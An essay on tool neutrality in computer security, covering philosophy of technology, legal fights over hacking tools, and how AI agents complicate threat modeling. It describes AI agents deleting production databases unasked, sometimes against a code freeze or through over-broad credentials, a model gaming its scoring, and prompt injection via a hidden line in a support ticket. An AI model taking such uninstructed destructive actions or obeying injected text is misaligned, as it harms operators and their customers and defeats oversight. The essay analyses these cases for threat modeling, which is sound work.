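# Tool neutrality in security practice and which AI threats get modeled

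## The neutrality claim and the parts of a threat model

When asked whether a tool is dangerous, computer security practitioners often answer, "It depends who wields it." A program that guesses thousands of passwords a minute can help a company find its own weak accounts or help a thief break into them. The answer reflects tool neutrality, the view that a tool is neither good nor bad in itself and that any harm should be traced to whoever used it. Practitioners now say the same of artificial intelligence, including systems that run commands, send messages and spend money without a person approving each step. Such a system can do damage that nobody ordered, and practitioners who trace harm only to people may overlook that damage when they work out what could go wrong.

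### Three claims in one sentence

"It depends who wields it" combines a moral claim, a causal claim and a practical claim, and a person can accept one without the others.

The moral claim is that tools have no values. In *Smart Shields, Smarter Threats*, Hood (2025), who runs the security company ANSecurity, called technology "a fundamentally morally neutral thing" and gave AI as another example.

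The causal claim is that harm begins with a user's intent. Lawrence Pingree, a vice president at the company Dispersive, wrote of security tools: "In the right hands, it defends; in the wrong hands, it attacks." Security Boulevard's *Security Tools* (2025) repeated his line and his advice that defenders must understand how malicious people can use protective tools to attack. That advice comes close to the practical claim, that analysts should study the user and not the tool. But Pingree does not fully hold the practical claim, because he adds that some tools lend themselves to both uses because of a property of the tools themselves, their versatility.

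A landslide can bury houses even though it has no values and no user. Similarly, the moral claim could be true of an AI model while the causal claim is false. Someone who accepts the causal claim can also reject the practical one. Even if every abuse of a password-guessing program starts with a bad intention, limiting login attempts may be easier than finding out who has bad intentions. In a looser version of the causal claim, harm begins with a user's intent or mistake. Most practitioners would probably fall back on this version if pressed, since they have met careless administrators.

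The causal and practical claims bear directly on which AI threats belong in a security plan, because they guide where an analyst looks for threats. Philosophers have argued over the moral claim since the 1950s, but settling it either way would do little to decide which threats to include.

### Threat models and the four questions

A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it and what its owners will do about that. The fifteen practitioners behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* define the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A representation is often a diagram that traces how data moves between the system's parts. Most modern methods follow four questions, which the security consultant Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, set out at length in a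 white paper, *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024):

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

(The Manifesto has "a good enough job" in the last one, a slightly more forgiving standard.)

None of the four questions mentions an attacker. The second, "What can go wrong?", covers a burst pipe over the server room as well as a burglar in it, and the Manifesto warns practitioners against "exaggerating attention on adversaries, assets, or techniques". A threat model becomes attacker-centered when its makers answer the second question by asking what a hostile person would try. Many teams answer it with STRIDE or a similar ready-made method; STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Adrienne Dandy, who works at Shostack's firm, argues in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives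 AI disruption* that the four questions carry over to AI because they never depended on the type of software. That seems right about the questions, but it leaves open how people answer them.

Written definitions of "threat" are just as broad. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, collects the definitions from its own publications in a glossary. Most of those in the entry *threat* begin with "any circumstance or event" that could do harm through an information system, so a threat doesn't require an attacker. Everyday usage is sometimes narrower. According to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, some groups within security use "threat" to mean a threat actor, that is, a person or organization, which makes the causal claim part of the word's meaning.

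A threat source is whatever starts a harmful event. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which dates from 2012, sorts threat sources into four types:

- adversarial: people, groups or states that set out to exploit an organization's dependence on computers
- accidental: individuals who make errors in their everyday work
- structural: equipment or software that fails
- environmental: fires, floods and failures of outside infrastructure such as the power grid

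The same guide defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, which can be in a procedure as well as a program. An attacker, or adversary, is a person, group or government that does harm or intends to.

Engineers commonly use "security" to mean protection against deliberate harm and "safety" to mean protection against harm of any origin, especially accidents. NIST's definition of information security doesn't quite fit this division, because it depends on whether an access, change or deletion was unauthorized, and a well-meaning employee can do something unauthorized. So an analyst can't use NIST's definitions to justify excluding harm without malice from a security review.

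### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools with which it takes actions over many steps. The definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint guide from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, names two components: at least one generative model, and "scaffolding" software that equips the model to take "a range of discretionary actions". (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most of the field writes AI.)

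The operator, meaning the company or person running the agent, states a goal in ordinary language. The scaffolding passes the goal to the model together with a list of available tools. The model produces text, and when the text contains a command, the scaffolding runs the command and returns the result to the model. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished.

A programmer wrote the agent's loop and list of tools, but nobody wrote the sequence of commands it runs. In an ordinary backup script, the line that deletes old files is in the source code, where a colleague can read it before it runs. An agent's delete command does not exist until the model generates it in response to the goal and the results of earlier commands. A reviewer cannot delete a rule such as "if the update fails, delete the database" from the model, because the model is a very large set of numbers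 adjusted by training, with no such rules written in it. The software also usually adds some randomness when it picks each word, so two runs on the same task can differ. NIST, NSA and CISA give this "nondeterministic nature", along with the capacity for autonomous action, as the reason agents raise problems beyond established cybersecurity practice.

Saying that an agent "chose" an action means only that the model produced it at run time and no person specified it. The word implies nothing about awareness or desire.

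### One deleted database, four causes

NIST illustrates threat sources with a server that goes offline. A flood of hostile traffic could do it, or a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure. An AI agent invites the same exercise. Suppose that a retailer uses an agent to maintain its software, and that the agent holds credentials for the production database, the live one with the customers' orders in it. One evening the agent issues a command that deletes the database. Any of these could lie behind it:

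- An employee with a grudge tells the agent to delete the database.
- An outsider sends in a support ticket with a hidden line of text that tells any AI reading it to delete the database. The agent reads the ticket and obeys.
- An administrator setting up a test system enters the production database's address by mistake. A colleague tells the agent to wipe the test database, and the agent wipes the real one.
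- An engineer asks the agent to get a failing software update to install. The update clashes with the existing records. An empty database would not clash, so the agent deletes the full one and creates another.

In all four stories, the same orders are gone, the log shows the same command from the same account, and the retailer needs the same backup. The people involved played different parts. The employee and the outsider each intended the loss. The administrator didn't intend it but made the mistake that directly caused it. In the story of the failing update, no one wanted the deletion or typed a wrong address. Somebody had earlier given the agent more access than it needed, and a developer had released a model that takes such shortcuts. Those decisions matter for blame and repair, but the excessive access was also there in the other three stories, and it doesn't explain why the command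 came when it did.

Asking what a hostile or careless person might do will lead an analyst to the grudge, the ticket and the wrong address, but not to the shortcut. A safeguard against the employee may happen to stop the shortcut too.

The shortcut also doesn't fit neatly into NIST's four types of threat source. Accidental sources are individuals, and the agent isn't one. Structural sources cover software that fails through aging, exhausted resources or conditions outside its expected operating range, but this software ran as built. NIST offers the list as a starting point for organizations to adapt, so an assessor could stretch "structural" to fit. Estimating the likelihood would still be hard. The guide has assessors judge the likelihood of adversarial events from the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and that of other events from historical evidence and other data. There is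 little historical evidence for a newly released model.

*Misuse* is a person deliberately using a working AI system to do harm, as the employee in the example does. An *attack on an AI system* is a person corrupting, deceiving or stealing the system. The support ticket is an attack that uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator. A *model-originated failure* is harm from an action that the model chose and that no operator, user or attacker asked for. The wrong address is an ordinary human error that an agent acted on, so it fits none of these terms.

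US officials have categorized AI threats in more than one way. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), proposes two categories. In "AI under attack," the AI is the object, as in prompt injection and model theft. In "misuse or malfunction," the AI is the subject, and the category includes both a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon and a model that games its own scoring. That grouping may suit incident responders, who have to deal with harm from an AI system in both cases. It is wrong for testing the causal claim, because it combines cases that have the intending user the claim predicts, such as the criminal, with malfunctions that have no such user.

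The later guide from NIST, NSA and CISA comes much closer. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's limits. Actions are "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed them, so actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed. The agencies add that a control incident comes from an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a computer system or to the data on it. A control incident requires a breached limit but need not hurt anyone outside the operator's own systems, whereas a model-originated failure requires harm. The shortcut in the retailer's database would be both.

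### Vague instructions

Real cases are rarely as clear-cut as the example. In one of the clearer ones, from July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, as Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, said a "code and action freeze" was in force at the time. If his account is right, the deletion broke a standing prohibition and is hard to call a misunderstanding about scope.

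In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a different account, which Techzine relayed. He said the agent was working in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the system) when it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it unasked. It used an access token that was meant for a limited function but in practice gave broad permissions over the company's cloud hosting. In this account, the agent chose the deletion and a human misconfiguration made it possible. Crane had an obvious interest in blaming the agent, but his account is more specific than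 the OECD's summary, which is labeled "AI generated".

Cases are hardest when the instruction arguably covered the damage. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the website DataTalks.Club, lost two and a half years of data when an AI coding assistant ran destructive commands during a server migration. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Migrations often end with removing the old servers, so a request to migrate may include a request to delete something. How much deletion the request covers depends on its wording, the context and what a sensible colleague would have assumed.

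NIST, NSA and CISA deal with part of the problem by counting breaches of "implicit" policies, so an agent can overstep a limit that nobody wrote down. They also advise operators to spell out the scope of a task. A rough test for the remaining cases is whether the operator would have recognized the command as part of the request if they had seen it just before it ran. The test gives no answer when the operator had no view, which must be common. In such cases, a believer in tool neutrality will tend to blame the user for not being clearer, while someone worried about AI will tend to blame the model, so the two will report different numbers from the same incidents.

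Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects internal breaches of company policy, rather than malicious attacks, to cause at least 80 percent of unauthorized AI transactions, TechTarget reported. His examples are oversharing information, unacceptable use and "misguided AI behavior". If he is right, a purely attacker-centered threat model would miss most of these transactions. But his forecast has the same difficulty. It combines careless employees with errant agents, so readers can't tell what share the AI causes. Porter also said that the field has no shared definition of an AI incident.

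## Philosophers on whether technology is neutral, from 1954

Philosophers of technology have mostly debated the moral claim that tools have no values, and most now reject it. Few have separately asked whether harm has to begin with a user's intent.

### Heidegger's objection

In his 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger started from two definitions he thought everyone knew: technology is a means to an end, and technology is a human activity. He accepted this instrumental view as "uncannily correct". A jet aircraft is more complicated than a weather vane, but people built both for their own purposes.

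Heidegger thought this view was correct but missed what matters. An old wooden bridge across the Rhine leaves the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns it into a supplier of water pressure, and people come to see the Rhine, like coal and soil, as stock to be used on demand. He thought anyone who regards technology as neutral won't notice this change in outlook and so is subject to it "in the worst possible way". According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025), he wanted people to learn to set technology aside without rejecting it.

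Someone who believes technology is neutral can accept all of this and still point out that the dam's operators decide when to open the gates. Heidegger described an outlook that he thought came with modern technology in general, so his account can't help anyone tell which devices are dangerous. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg made much the same complaint in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (2003), arguing that Heidegger's account is too abstract to distinguish efficient weapons from efficient medicines. Heidegger did write that the wish to master technology grows more urgent "the more technology threatens to slip from human control". But he went on to question that wish, and never asked how people might lose control of a particular machine.

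### Bridges and guns

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, applied the argument to particular objects in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). His most famous example was some two hundred low overpasses above the parkways of Long Island. Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that buses could not pass, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transit away from the beaches. If so, the overpasses kept people out every day without any driver intending harm. The claim that "it depends who wields it" fails in this case because nobody wields an overpass, though the harm still began with a person, the designer.

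Whether Moses did this is doubtful. Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Bernward Joerges disputed that evidence in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999). Joerges wrote that social studies of technology rely on "pious stories" that scholars hand down until they become almost doctrine. The same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper listed the bridges among "urban legends" in the title of an article.

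Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, thinks the argument doesn't depend on the history, because one possible counterexample refutes the claim that artifacts *cannot* embody values. He is right about the logic, but an imaginary bridge doesn't show how often designers build values into artifacts. Douglas Allchin (2000), in *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of "Thinking about"*, gives undisputed examples, such as right-handed scissors and buildings without access for disabled people. He also mentions a gun with a two-part trigger that needs adult hands, which makes a killing by a child less likely without changing any child's intentions.

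Philosophers of technology often discuss guns because of the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." The French sociologist Bruno Latour answered that the gun and the gunman form a combined agent, different from either alone. "You are another subject because you hold the gun," he wrote in a passage that appears in *how guns change people* (2012), and he thought the gun became another object too. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek similarly attributed the agency in a shooting to "the assembly of both" gun and gunman.

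Part of the evidence for this view is how carrying a gun feels, and people's reports differ. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Boaz Miller recalls that the M-16 he carried for about three years of military service in a non-combat role felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. So Latour may be right about some people and some guns. Even then, the combination of person and gun depends on the person, because a gun can't shoot anyone by itself.

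Feenberg turned from the gunman to the society around him. In *On Guns and other Devices* he describes how the Tokugawa government of Japan collected the country's guns and put gun makers under its control. The likely reason was that an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai who had practiced with a sword since childhood. Swords favored an aristocracy in a way that guns didn't, whatever any one owner wanted. This is a better example of a technology with politics in it than the bridges are. It also shows people firmly in control of a technology, since a government got rid of guns by decree for about 250 years.

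### Pitt's defense of neutrality

Philosophers seldom defend neutrality at length, but the American philosopher Joseph Pitt does. In his 2000 book *Thinking About Technology*, he called tools "inherently ideologically neutral" and wrote that people who fear technology as a force in itself "really fear men". Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, quotes both remarks and objects that a weapon can't be neutral if its makers designed it for indiscriminate killing and nobody can use it any other way. Pitt gave his full argument in a 2014 chapter, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". The argument depends on a demand for evidence, a definition of values and a point about decisions.

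Pitt asks where the values in an object can be seen. The blueprint of a Long Island overpass gives the clearance above the road and the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled reason to call the clearance, rather than the depth, Moses's racism. He sees bricks and stones in the finished bridge, but no values. He also asks whose values an object would hold, since Virginia Tech's football stadium means prestige to the university's president and a step toward a professional career to the players. Pitt concludes that if nobody can find values in an object by examining it, the object either has none or has them only in a trivial sense.

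Miller replies that values can be present where people overlook them. City benches have dividers that stop homeless people from lying down, and most passersby never notice. His test for finding values, the Values-Principle, holds that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if performing that function well requires certain physical features, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The bench dividers probably pass this test, but a password-guessing program probably doesn't, because a company looking for its own weak accounts needs the same speed as a thief. One of the security profession's standard examples therefore seems to remain neutral under a test designed to refute neutrality.

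An article in OEB Insights distinguishes a technology "at rest", with no moral forces acting on it, from one on which opposing forces balance, and denies that any technology is ever at rest. On this view, the password guesser pulls toward both defense and theft. Heyndels considers a similar fallback for defenders of neutrality, in which an artifact's values cancel out, but he doubts that anyone could add them up. Even if the pulls did balance on average, that would be little help to a company facing a thief.

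Heyndels also thinks that Miller's replies to Pitt fail. Somebody could still identify a value that is hard to notice, so the benches don't meet Pitt's demand for evidence. Miller says that a danger sign's physical features, such as its reflective surface, help it embody the value of safety. A defender of neutrality can answer that the meaning comes from the people who read the sign, not from the metal.

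Heyndels instead objects to Pitt's list of bricks and stones. Weight, color and shape describe a physical object, but describing it as a bridge, or as any other artifact, requires mentioning its function and somebody's intention. A hammer or a car can malfunction, and its mass and shape alone don't settle what would count as working properly. Historians and sociologists routinely establish functions and intentions from evidence, as in the dispute over Moses. A sea dike's function is to keep people safe from floods, so evidence of that function is also evidence of the value.

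This is the best reply to Pitt's demand. A defender can still say that the purposes belong to people, and Heyndels largely agrees. He traces the values in artifacts to people's intentions or their culpable blindness. Culpable blindness covers some unintended harm. In 2009, for example, an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and Heyndels thinks the makers may be to blame for not knowing better. A defender could give up the word "neutral", keep the rule that responsibility belongs to people, and lose very little.

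Pitt's definition of values is weaker. He calls a value an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. Bridges don't endorse anything, so this definition alone rules out their having values. Miller instead defines a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, and points out that he can value the beauty of mathematics with no urge to do mathematics. Heyndels offers a simpler correction, that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, rather than the act of endorsing it. Pitt, a pragmatist, could insist that values that motivate nobody make no difference to anything, but he would need to argue for that.

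Pitt's point about decisions is harder to dismiss. He argues that all human decisions involve values, so finding values in a technology shows nothing special about technology. For example, engineers who can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a cheaper one they understand less well have to weigh safety against cost, and Pitt grants that the ceiling reflects how they weighed them. Miller answers that decisions built into physical things go on having effects after the people who made them have died and public opinion has changed. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people with disabilities, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up again. As of 2016, computers from the 1970s with 8-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal.

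A defender can say that laws and customs last too. Miller grants this but thinks that replacing technology on a large scale has difficulties of its own. That seems right for a subway. It is less clear for software, which owners can sometimes change in an afternoon, although the floppy disks suggest that software can also be hard to replace. Miller also uses Moses's bridges here, treating Winner's story as true for the sake of argument, but his point doesn't depend on them.

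Pitt also worried that people would blame their tools. "Machines don't make you do anything," he wrote. Miller replies that arms dealers use neutrality as an excuse too, and that a low bridge does make bus passengers go somewhere else. Because people can use either view as an excuse, that danger is no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Morrow on what tools make easy

The philosopher David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, asks how inventions change behavior rather than what objects contain. An invention reduces the money, time or effort needed to reach some goal. In his example, Iris loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Let B be the value she places on a Broadway show, L the value she places on the local show, and c the value she loses for each hour of travel. With a six-hour round trip, she chooses the local show if B − 6c is less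 than L. A fast train cuts the round trip to two hours, and although her tastes haven't changed, she now goes to Broadway if B − 2c is more than L.

The same mechanism can do damage. Industrial fishing gear makes it easy to take more than a fair share of the fish. A crew that holds back alone loses money without saving the fish, so every crew overfishes and all end up worse off. Television makes an idle evening more attractive than learning an instrument, at least to people who overvalue immediate pleasure. Morrow calls these preferences "minimally decent", meaning that nobody deserves condemnation just for having them. He therefore rejects the thesis that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users are vicious or ignorant.

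A defender can reply that overfishing *is* a vice. Morrow answers that morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, particularly when one person's sacrifice achieves nothing, and that saying a technology would be harmless among saints is no defense of it. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a 2017 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), finds the line harder to draw. He thinks a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. That seems a fair judgment of the fisherman, but someone who has to protect the fish must take ordinary selfishness as given and look at the gear. So Morrow's argument works well against the security slogan's practical claim that analysts should study the user and not the tool.

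Morrow's argument disputes less of the causal claim. The train doesn't push Iris onto Broadway; Morrow stresses that it changes only her incentives, and that his model doesn't imply that technology is autonomous.

### Neutrality and control

Whether technology is autonomous is a separate dispute from whether it is neutral. Feenberg separates the two in a table, which covers whether technology carries values and whether people can decide how it develops.

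| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Value-laden** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Instrumentalism, which Feenberg considers the standard modern view, treats technology as a means to whatever ends people choose. Determinists agree that technology is neutral but think technical progress drives history and societies have to adapt to it. Substantivists think technology brings with it a way of life that people can't keep out. Feenberg counts Heidegger as a substantivist, and in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* he adds the French theorist Jacques Ellul, who wrote that technique "has become autonomous". Feenberg's own position, critical theory, is that technologies carry values and that people could choose other values by making design more democratic.

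Whether technology is neutral and whether it is autonomous are separate questions. Pitt, an instrumentalist, rejected autonomous technology in a separate chapter of his 2000 book, as Allchin notes. Miller, Heyndels and Morrow all argue against neutrality, but none of them argues that technology has escaped human control. In Feenberg's table, they belong in the box below Pitt's, where technology carries values but humans still control it. Showing that tools carry values therefore does not show that a tool can start a harm itself. A bench that keeps homeless people from sleeping on it, for example, carries a value but does exactly what the city wanted.

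By "autonomous" Feenberg means that people can't decide the next step in technical development, and he says outright that he doesn't mean technology makes itself. So even the left-hand column doesn't quite cover tools that start harm. A country could vote on which AI agents to allow, and so have the kind of control he hopes for, and one of those agents could still delete a retailer's database to get a failing update to install. Another country might be unable to stop an arms race but own missiles that fly exactly where its officers aim them. Model-originated failure concerns control over what one device does while it is running, which philosophers had little reason to ask about when they argued from hammers, guns and bridges.

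The basic argument for neutrality, as Morrow presents it, starts from the premise that an invention affects the world only "through some agent's use" of it, where the agent is a human being, or through other people's reactions to that possible use. Morrow attacks later steps in the argument but does not dispute this premise. Heyndels mentions that AI systems might develop technologies of their own, but sets such cases aside to keep his subject manageable. He adds that rejecting neutrality should not become a way to shift responsibility onto a "non-human agency".

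Danaher came closer in 2017, when he wrote that neutrality might lose its appeal once technology had preferences of its own and acted on them. He judged that "We are almost there, but not quite." His condition is stricter than security requires, since the retailer's agent could delete the database without having preferences in any deep sense.

Recent writing on AI can confuse the question further. *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (2025) lists technological neutrality among "pervasive but contested" ideologies in AI, but first defines it as the principle that regulation should not depend on the technical means used to provide a service. A regulator could follow that principle and still believe that every tool is full of values.

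A defender of neutrality can still attribute the deleted database to the ignorance of the retailer's engineer, who wanted an update installed and didn't know what the agent would do. In Morrow's formulation, harm that decent users cause out of ignorance doesn't count against a tool's neutrality. His example is thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects. Danaher objects that this clause makes neutrality too easy to establish, and would apply it only when users are to blame for their ignorance. But whether or not the engineer was to blame for not knowing how the agent behaves, the way to find out is to study the agent.

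## Legal and professional disputes over hacking tools, from 1995

Security practitioners concluded that "it depends who wields it" through disputes over particular programs, without needing Joseph Pitt's defense of neutrality. Banning those programs would have hurt many of the people who protect computers.

### SATAN and Metasploit

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN), a free program that examined networks from the outside. Farmer had already written COPS, possibly the earliest vulnerability scanner, according to *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014). *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher) describes how SATAN moved through a section of the internet, probed each machine that responded and reported the weaknesses it found. It examined services such as file sharing and file transfer, according to the CERT Coordination Center,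 a US team that handles computer security emergencies. The program could help an administrator find weaknesses in her own network or an intruder find them in someone else's.

On the day of the release, The Independent warned that SATAN would put "enormous power into the hands of malicious hackers". It quoted an industry newspaper that had compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes".

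Farmer and Venema defended the program by arguing that computers were becoming both more dependent on networks and more vulnerable, so administrators needed a way to check them. They also gave defenders a head start. Their *Summary* (1995) set out a plan in which selected expert sites would get the program on February 24, selected major sites on March 15, and everyone else on April 5. The public would get the documentation on March 15. CERT's staff examined a test version and wrote an advisory about it.

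Four days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995), in *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, joked that the internet had survived the "hordes of hackers armed with SATAN". Wolfgang Ley of the German response team DFN-CERT replied that SATAN's developers had never designed it to exploit problems on other people's sites. Four quiet days were weak evidence, and Klaus's company sold its own scanner. But SATAN's reputation did recover. O'Reilly's *PROTECTING NETWORKS WITH SATAN* (1998) called it "a powerful aid for system administrators", although the publisher had a commercial interest in promoting the subject of its book.

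Ley's defense doesn't work for Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003. Metasploit is a collection of working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a machine, so it was designed for breaking in. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find, and these testers use Metasploit to show that a weakness is real. Criminals also use it and can run the same commands, but without the owner's consent.

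### The Budapest Convention and Germany's section 202c

Lawmakers who wanted to punish the supply of hacking tools had to define which tools they meant. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which states began signing in Budapest in November 2001, requires its members to outlaw unauthorized access to computers, interception of data, and interference with data or systems. Article 6 extends this to making, selling or obtaining programs "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" such offenses, but only if the person intends that somebody will commit an offense with them. A separate paragraph exempts authorized testing and the protection of computer systems. The official explanatory report calls the design requirement a "reasonable compromise" that will usually exclude dual-use devices, which have both legitimate and criminal uses.

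Article 6 also covers passwords, but it does not require them to be designed for committing an offence. A stolen password looks the same as one an employee uses properly, so guilt has to depend entirely on intent.

In 2007 Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code as section 202c. Anyone who prepared computer espionage by making, obtaining or distributing "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an act" risked up to a year in prison. The section left out the word "primarily", and the government said in its explanation of the bill that crime need only be one of a program's purposes. At a parliamentary hearing that year, the legal expert Stuckenberg warned that people can commit these offenses with harmless everyday programs, so mere suitability for crime must not be enough. The government gave assurances that it wasn't, and parliament's legal committee added that courts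 should read "purpose" in line with Article 6, but parliament left the wording unchanged.

Three people challenged the law in Germany's Constitutional Court. One managed a company that ran penetration tests, partly with malicious software his staff collected from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a professor in Berlin, gave his students security tools through a website that outsiders could also use, and assumed that a few students misused them. The third was a Linux user who feared that just installing nmap, a common network scanner, was a crime.

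Two expert groups then presented the judges with arguments very close to tool neutrality. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, argued that a program's purpose always comes from the situation in which someone uses it, so a law can't assign one in advance. The German Informatics Society argued that attack programs are indispensable for testing defenses.

Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) declined to take up the complaints in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) because it found that section 202c didn't apply to what the three were doing. It read the section as covering only programs that someone developed or modified with the intention of committing these offenses. That intention must also show outwardly, for example in the program's form or in advertising aimed at illegal use. It is not enough for a program to be suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. The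 judges relied partly on dictionaries, including the Brothers Grimm's, that define a purpose as something a person intends.

The court therefore accepted that purposes come from people, but it considered the developer's purpose first, while the Chaos Computer Club had considered each user's. Under the court's reading, some programs can be criminal tools, which someone who thinks all tools are neutral would deny.

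Some of the testing company's malicious software could well have been the kind the section covers. The manager was still protected, because the section also requires that a person be preparing a crime, and a break-in ordered by the client is authorized. The court suggested that he document his procedures and his clients' permission. He would lose this protection if he posted the software publicly, expecting criminals to use it and accepting that they would. The judges didn't decide whether the professor had accepted his students' misuse, because the section didn't cover his tools.

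Nearly four years later, a draft amendment in a commission of the Bundestag (2013), the German parliament, still mentioned uncertainty among security companies and universities about their position.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In December 2013, the 41 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added surveillance systems to their controls. The digital rights group EFF traces the change to reports that linked Western surveillance products to human rights abuses in countries such as Bahrain and Libya. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they meant to restrict trade in these commercial systems, not to control the exploits that researchers study.

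The definition of "intrusion software" was much broader than that aim. In comments to the US government, EFF (2015) singled out the language covering "modification of the standard execution path of a program" that lets it run "externally provided instructions". Many attacks work this way, but so do ordinary security products that hook into other programs to monitor them for problems. The Christian Science Monitor reported that, read strictly, the definition could cover an automatic update to the Chrome browser, although officials later clarified that they didn't intend it to be so broad.

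The controls applied to systems that create, deliver or direct intrusion software and to technology for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that this left exploit research unrestricted. But Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* argued that the technology clause would have covered demonstration exploits and programs that find vulnerabilities automatically. Lawfare's reading seems closer to the text, since a researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign manufacturer often has to explain how to exploit it.

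*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015) proposed to put the controls into US law, and American researchers objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the "overbroad, vague" wording would damage US cyber-defense companies and researchers. After many such comments, the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal.

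In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from their 2013 controls. Virus Bulletin, which had worried that the old wording would stop defenders from sharing information about networks of hijacked computers, welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). Katie Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the change for the United States, wrote in The Hill that every other member had already implemented the 2013 controls. Researchers elsewhere had therefore been working for some time under the text that Americans found unworkable. Their regulators may have read it narrowly, or some researchers may have quietly stopped sharing information.

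The United States later adopted its own rule. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that it restricts exports intended for malicious activity and exports to certain countries and governments, while broadly allowing network testing, disclosure and incident response. Whether a company may send a program abroad now depends heavily on who will receive it and why. The rule is complicated enough that the government published an extensive FAQ.

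### Judging purpose and authorization

These disputes gave practitioners good reason to judge a tool by why someone has it and whether the target's owner consented, and to distrust bans based on what a tool can do. Defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, because the surest way to test a system's security is to try to break into it. Defenders are also easier to deter, since a penetration testing company is easy to find and its managers can be imprisoned. Section 202c did little to stop criminals from getting malicious software online or from abroad, as the Chaos Computer Club told the court.

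The German government said repeatedly that it didn't want to punish security testing, and the Wassenaar negotiators had surveillance companies in mind, but both groups produced wording that frightened the defenders they meant to spare. Anyone who proposes restricting a security tool because of what it can do should have to explain how they would avoid the same result.

Practitioners drew a narrower rule from these disputes than the slogan that tools are neutral. The German court considered how developers had built and advertised a program, and good intentions don't excuse a tester who breaks into a company without its consent. But each part of the rule concerns a person: the developer, the user, the owner of the target or whoever receives a copy. A rule about people was enough for SATAN and Metasploit, which do what their code specifies once somebody runs them.

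### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic applied much the same rule to a language model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In one test on Firefox it produced 181 working exploits, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a complete one by morning.

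Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work, rather than putting it on general sale. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say the model's ability to combine its findings into complete attacks worried them most.

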